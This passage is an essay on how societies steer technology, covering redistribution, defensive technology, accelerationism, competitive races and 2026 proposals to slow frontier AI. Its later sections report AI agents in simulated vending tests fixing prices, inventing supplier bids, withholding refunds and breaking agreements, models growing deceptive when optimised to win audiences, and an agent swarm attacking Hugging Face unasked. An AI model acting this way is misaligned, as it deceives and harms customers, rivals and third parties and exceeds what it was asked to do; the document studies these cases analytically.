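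Okun compared redistribution to carrying money in a leaky bucket, because some of it is lost on the way. Suppose one technology would earn its owners 100 and workers nothing, while another would earn the owners 30 and workers 50. The first creates more wealth. If a fifth of any tax is lost, the government can take 62.5 from the owners and deliver 50 to the workers. The owners keep 37.5, so everyone does at least as well as under the second technology. If 60% is lost, the government would need to take 125 to deliver 50, which is more than the owners have. The second technology is the better way to get 50 to workers whenever more than about 29% would be lost.

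Korinek and Stiglitz also argue that as technology makes labour less valuable, steering at first becomes more useful, but past a certain point its benefits decline and redistribution becomes the better policy. If machines could do nearly everything more cheaply, protecting jobs would sacrifice a great deal of output to preserve work that people no longer needed to do. Steering should then aim increasingly at wellbeing instead of labour productivity.

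To apply any of this, a government has to know how a technology will affect the demand for workers. Korinek and Stiglitz list what to look for, including how well the technology complements labour, how much of the cost of the goods goes to workers, and how well paid the affected workers are. In an early draft from 2021, they gave intelligent assistants as an example of a helpful innovation. But even an assistant can put people out of work. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024. If a tool made each of them 50% more productive, about 107,000 could do the same work, and the rest would keep their jobs only if airlines bought more maintenance. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that such tools can reduce employment, and say that only technologies that create new tasks for people are unambiguously good for workers.

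The economist Joshua Gans argues in *wtf is pro worker ai* that the category of "pro-worker" AI is confused. Expertise commands high pay partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a skill to more people may lower the pay of those who already had it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore regard such tools as mixed for workers. Gans replies that teaching everyone to read had the same effect, and nobody calls universal education bad for workers. He is right that the term "pro-worker" hides a conflict between workers. His objection is weaker against Korinek and Stiglitz, whose framework considers which workers gain and how much they earn. A tool that let nursing assistants do some of a consultant's work might lower the consultant's pay and still be worth encouraging.

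### Protection first

Some people worry more about technologies that could kill on a large scale than about jobs. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for research funders. They distinguished technologies that make a dangerous one safer, those that defend against it, and substitutes that provide the same benefit with less risk.

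The best argument for this approach is that the order in which technologies are developed can matter even if they all arrive eventually. Suppose a method of making dangerous viruses becomes widely available in ten years and a reliable defence in fifteen. If each year in between carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6%. Developing the defence three years sooner cuts it to about 4%. This doesn't require anyone to give up a technology. The money spent on speeding up the defence might otherwise have made a profitable product slightly cheaper.

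Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered a version called d/acc in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. "Acc" stands for acceleration, and "d" for defence, decentralisation and several other things. He would speed up work on cleaner indoor air, secure software and ways for the public to check claims. He favours such defences partly because they do not require everyone to trust one authority to decide who is dangerous. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people stay independent without an emperor to protect them.

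Markets tend to undersupply defensive technology. A landlord who installs good air filters pays the whole bill, but much of the benefit goes to people whom the tenants would otherwise have infected. Leaving the filters out lowers the cost per square metre, but an efficiency calculation that included the benefit to those people might well favour installing them. The case for defensive technology is therefore partly a case for measuring costs and benefits more completely.

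It can be hard to tell which technologies count as defensive. Research into how viruses escape the immune system helps vaccine designers and could also help an attacker. Software that finds security holes lets a company fix its own systems or break into someone else's. Even a perfect missile shield, which only stops weapons, might encourage its owner to start a war. Funders therefore have to judge who will use a technology first and whether defenders can act on it faster than attackers, and those facts change. General-purpose AI is harder to judge than clean air or vaccines because it could speed up both attack and defence. Buterin acknowledged in 2025 that defences might come too slowly if extremely capable AI arrived within a few years, and he began to consider ways of slowing AI as well.

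### The case for speed

Effective accelerationism, a movement that became popular in Silicon Valley, rejects most of this caution. Its supporters want fast, unconstrained technological development, above all of AI. O'Neill and colleagues, who oppose the movement, list among its main claims that everything good comes from growth and that free markets are the best way to organise a technological society.

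The movement's strongest point is that delay also harms people. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year. If better AI would bring an effective vaccine for everyone a year sooner, deciding to wait a year would lead to about that many deaths, and nobody would hold an inquiry into them. The earlier argument about hospitals that waste money has the same form.

But speed alone does not distinguish the vaccine from the self-service till. The claim that markets will select the worthwhile technologies assumes that whatever sells is worth having, and that buyers and sellers bear the consequences of what they do. Neither assumption holds for a malaria vaccine, whose users are mostly too poor to pay much, or for a landlord's air filters. O'Neill and colleagues worry more about this faith in markets than about the faith in technology.

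The American economist Tyler Cowen makes a more careful case in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He argues that societies should maximise the sustainable rate of economic growth, because growth compounds. Income that grows by 1% a year is 2.7 times as high after a century, while at 2% it is 7.2 times as high. Cowen gives people in the future nearly the same weight as people today, so few present benefits outweigh a lasting rise in the growth rate. His measure of growth includes leisure and the environment as well as ordinary output, and he treats human rights as constraints on maximising it. His proposal therefore avoids some of the objections to maximising GDP.

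Cowen also answers the objection that nobody can predict the distant future. He argues that small effects may be lost in that uncertainty, but that a large and lasting rise in growth is among the few things whose benefits are big enough to act on. This is a reasonable argument about growth in general, but it doesn't determine whether a particular technology raises growth sustainably or puts everything at risk, which is what people disagree about with powerful AI.

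Once the future counts that much, safety can matter far more than speed. Suppose civilisation can expect to last another 10,000 years at about the same level. Reaching every future benefit a year sooner is then worth about one part in 10,000 of the total. Adding a 0.1% chance of losing everything reduces the expected total by ten times that amount. Bostrom made a similar argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), but with a much longer future, which favours safety far more strongly.

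However, developing technology faster may sometimes reduce the danger. Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which build up the longer the world stays vulnerable, from step risks, which come from making a transition. An asteroid strike is a state risk, so a civilisation that will eventually learn to deflect asteroids is safer if it learns sooner. The first use of a dangerous new technology is a step risk, and extra years of preparation may lower it. An accelerationist therefore needs to show that most of the danger comes from state risks. This seems unlikely for AI, since much of the feared harm comes from building systems before people can control them.

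### Choosing without a forecast

All these approaches need predictions, and the record of predicting technology is poor. Someone who wanted to protect bank tellers' jobs in 1975 would probably have opposed cash machines. The machines did reduce the number of tellers that each American branch needed, but this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and for decades the machines did not eliminate the job. The number of tellers has fallen since around 2010, as customers moved to banking on their phones.

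*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, concludes that governments cannot steer AI towards helping workers because AI's effects depend on millions of decisions by businesses and entrepreneurs. In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a more general dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive.

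These are good reasons to distrust detailed plans, but they also count against confident acceleration, because someone who cannot foresee a technology's effects cannot know they will be good. Governments also cannot avoid influencing which technologies are developed. They already pay for much basic research, and if they tax wages and machines differently, they change which inventions are profitable, whether or not anyone intended that.

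Gans suggests a more modest test, in which economists ask what the market fails to price, as it failed to price pollution from fossil fuels, before they recommend promoting one technology over another. Acemoglu and colleagues name some failures, including badly aligned incentives and an industry's tendency to continue in the direction it has started, but Gans finds it hard to see how these connect to their proposals. Taxing workers and machines more evenly passes his test fairly well, because it corrects a distortion without requiring officials to guess which jobs AI will create.

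Some protective technologies are worth developing even if the threat they guard against never occurs. A government can justify paying for better air filters in schools without knowing whether anyone will ever release an engineered virus, because the filters also reduce ordinary flu.

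## Whether competition leaves any choice

Air filters protect a school even if no other school buys them. Many choices about technology are different, because a company that chooses caution can lose business to a rival that doesn't. If that always happens, there may be no point in debating which values should guide AI, since competition will select them anyway. Ellul thought the most efficient method always wins, and this argument gives a reason why it might:

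1. A competitor who drops a costly value, such as human review of refusals, gains an advantage over those who keep it.
2. Until now, organisations have needed people to do the work, and those people could defend such values by objecting, striking or resigning. AI removes that need.
3. Nobody can keep a costly value alone for long, because rivals will take their customers, investors or territory.
4. Competitors cannot make a lasting agreement to keep it together.
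5. So the values that save the most money or win the most power will prevail, whatever people decide they want.

### Two insurers

Suppose two health insurers each decide whether people should review the refusals their software makes. The table gives their profits, with A's first.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops review | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

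A earns 1 more by dropping review, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both drop it and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If a law makes both insurers keep review, each earns 3 units of profit, so both have a reason to support the law. If the law covers only A, then A earns 1 and B earns 4, which is why companies object to rules that exempt their foreign rivals. A fine also keeps both insurers reviewing if its expected cost is more than 1 unit, so if inspectors catch one violation in five, the fine must be more than 5. Customers can have the same effect if an insurer that drops review alone loses more than 1 unit of profit to the insurer that keeps it. Keeping review is then the better choice whatever the other insurer does.

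The insurers may keep review without a law if they face each other every year. Suppose each keeps review until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. An insurer that drops review first gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, so it can expect to lose overall if the chance of a further year is always above 50%. If it can hide the change for two years, that chance must be above about 71%. And if one year's advantage lets it take over the whole market, there is no later year in which to punish it, so the threat doesn't deter it.

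All this assumes that the insurers themselves do better when both keep review. If each earned 3.5 when both dropped it, they would have no reason to agree to keep it, and patients would need a law that the industry opposed.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to whole societies, without assuming that an AI system rebels or that its abilities suddenly jump. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today largely because they cannot function without people. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also just by being necessary, an influence that is easy to overlook because it has never disappeared.

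In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% for over a century. Most people get money by working, and companies make what people with money want. If AI does the work, companies have less reason to make what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to push companies to replace workers with AI. Companies that let software decide will act faster than their rivals. A company can copy an AI system cheaply, while a human expert needs years of training. Rules on minimum wages, safety and social security apply to human workers but have few equivalents for AI. And people will stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which will leave employers with fewer skilled people to hire.

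If an economy grows from 100 to 400 while workers' share of income falls from 60% to 20%, workers earn 80 instead of 60 but have much less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the share falls to 10%, workers earn only 40, and they may have to compete with AI-run businesses for land and energy. The disempowerment is absolute when people can no longer meet their basic needs. Income from stocks or the state could make up for lost wages, but people would then depend on keeping their property rights or on the government's goodwill.

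A state funded by taxes on AI profits doesn't need its citizens' labour, so it might have less reason to treat them well or represent them. In culture, AI may replace people as artists and companions, and it may give states far more influence over what citizens believe. Each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, and favourable laws then raise their profits. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough to prevent this outcome. They offer some proposals but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

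*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI instead stalled for decades when it could do half of all jobs, companies and states would still need people for the other half, and those people could bargain. The speed of recent progress makes an early stall less likely but doesn't rule one out.

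The link between work and influence may also be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have won generous pensions because they vote in large numbers. But these states still depend on workers, most of whom hope to retire one day. States that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison because they depend less on workers. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast the economic conditions that produced them, and that it matters whether people build them before those conditions change.

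### Competing for customers and votes

Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI systems to follow bad incentives more effectively than people do, and there is some experimental evidence for this. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win customers, votes or attention in simulated settings, and measured how the content of the models' messages changed.

| Setting | Competitive gain | Change in the messages |
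|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% gain in vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models became less truthful even when explicitly told to stay truthful. This is a case of Goodhart's law, with the audience's approval as the proxy. The largest figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 1% of messages to 2.9%, or from 20% to 58%. The audiences were also simulated, whereas real customers can return a faulty product and tell their friends, and real voters can remember a broken promise. The results therefore apply better to a single round of competition than to companies that need the same customers next year.

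Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test of the same name by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety. An agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. In a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average in the ordinary test, and formed a price-fixing cartel in the competitive one.

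In July 2026, Andon Labs told three models to make more money than their rivals. Claude Opus 5 won with a record average balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The model invented bids to get better terms from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it also broke 11 agreements with rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had undercut the others first, after persuading them to accept a minimum price.

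Not all of this would harm the public, since customers gain when a member secretly breaks an agreement to keep prices high. The invented bids and withheld refunds are more clearly wrong. But the reports don't show how much of Opus 5's profit came from dishonesty, and a real business that behaved this way would risk lawsuits and lost customers.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely given up the deceptive negotiation of earlier versions, but it returned in Claude Fable 5. When Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it alone proposed fixing prices. All three faced the same competitive pressure, so that pressure alone doesn't explain the difference, and developers probably have some control over such behaviour. They may have little reason to use that control if buyers prefer whichever agent earns the most.

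### Laws that held

Governments have often stopped competitors from giving up a value to save money. In 1819 the British Parliament limited children's hours in cotton mills but provided no paid inspectors, and many owners ignored the law. The Factory Act of 1833 created four inspectors. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior argued that mills earned their whole net profit in the last hour of the day, so a ten-hour limit would ruin them. Parliament imposed that limit for women and young people in 1847, and the cotton industry kept growing through the 1850s. American states hesitated to restrict child labour while their neighbours allowed it, until Congress set a national standard in 1938.

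Agreements between countries are harder because no world government can enforce them, but some have worked. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, which gave them a reason to join, and every member of the United Nations has since done so. It helped that few companies made the chemicals and that substitutes were available.

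Self-regulation has a worse record. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts two cases. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, scientists helped keep research on new DNA techniques from getting ahead of what was known about its risks, but they were not commercial rivals. Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus when it hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and two crashes killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had left part of the safety approval to Boeing's employees.

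These cases refute the claim that no agreement can hold, but they are weaker evidence about a future in which companies and states no longer need most people. Workers won many labour laws because they could strike as well as vote, and AI may make strikes useless. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about this, people would do better to pass such laws while strikes still work.

### The attempt to slow AI in 2026

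People who work at AI companies have themselves made the argument from competition. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. It describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. They did not ask for a slowdown now, and in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz says he thinks this distinction won the letter much of its support.

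Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. The signatories know the industry well, but their belief that nobody will stop alone also excuses their employers for not slowing down, so it is not independent proof.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He proposes three steps:

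1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators address a weakness in the insurers' agreement, because a company that cheats cannot hide it for as long. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.

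Agreeing on limits also raises a legal problem, because American competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI* reports that Amodei asked for a limited exemption. Inc. Russia reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, referred to the same difficulty when he said the hard part was finding a method that neither looked like collusion nor shut out competitors. Agreeing to train models more slowly and agreeing to keep prices high both reduce competition, so officials would have to check that companies did not use an exemption for the first as cover for the second.

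Altman supported Amodei's essay and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also agreed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he doubted research would slow, though companies could hold back releases. If he is right, the public would see a slowdown while the race continued inside the companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed Amodei. Hindustan Times' *Trump doubles down on AI push amid industry-wide slowdown calls* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta preferred market-led safeguards and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed restrictions.

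The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that President Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and calling the warnings a hoax. His argument puts the United States and China in the same position as the two insurers. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei also wants to keep American export controls on chips, which gives China a reason to doubt that both sides would give up the same amount.

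David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said that a company worried about its own models could slow down without anyone's permission. He also suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would burden newer rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is equally wary of letting the leading company set the pace, but he supports regulation. He thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

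Some restraint has followed, most of it voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and external auditors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Trump announced the force on 4 October, under Clayton, the director of national intelligence. When Trump first described the idea, he said the force would look for wrongdoing under existing law without hindering the industry's growth.

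In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers stop at a common level of capability until they could monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains why such a limit is hard to define. One measure Pachocki suggests is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But each developer uses different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its score, so he wants to combine several measures. If a developer could choose its own measure, it could comply with the limit while building a more capable model than the limit was meant to allow.

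A week later, Amodei (2026) called for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and announced further steps by Anthropic, which delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that its smaller research projects continued. Amodei has said that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead, or about a ninth of a twelve-month one. The same site, which is not a strong source, reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

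OpenAI had also slowed down on its own. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. So Sacks was right that a company can slow down alone, at least for weeks, but neither company has shown that it could do so for years.

Anthropic's own rule is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, though it may lengthen this, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei thinks a much longer wait is necessary and wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days. Competition may not be the only reason for the difference, but one would expect such a difference from a company whose rivals have made no similar promise.

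A binding agreement might still fail, but nobody has tried one. By early December, a federal law had been proposed but not passed, mainly because of the president's opposition and a divided Congress, both of which could change. The US government also has the power to stop a model. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) mentions a temporary ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump boasted that his administration had stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.
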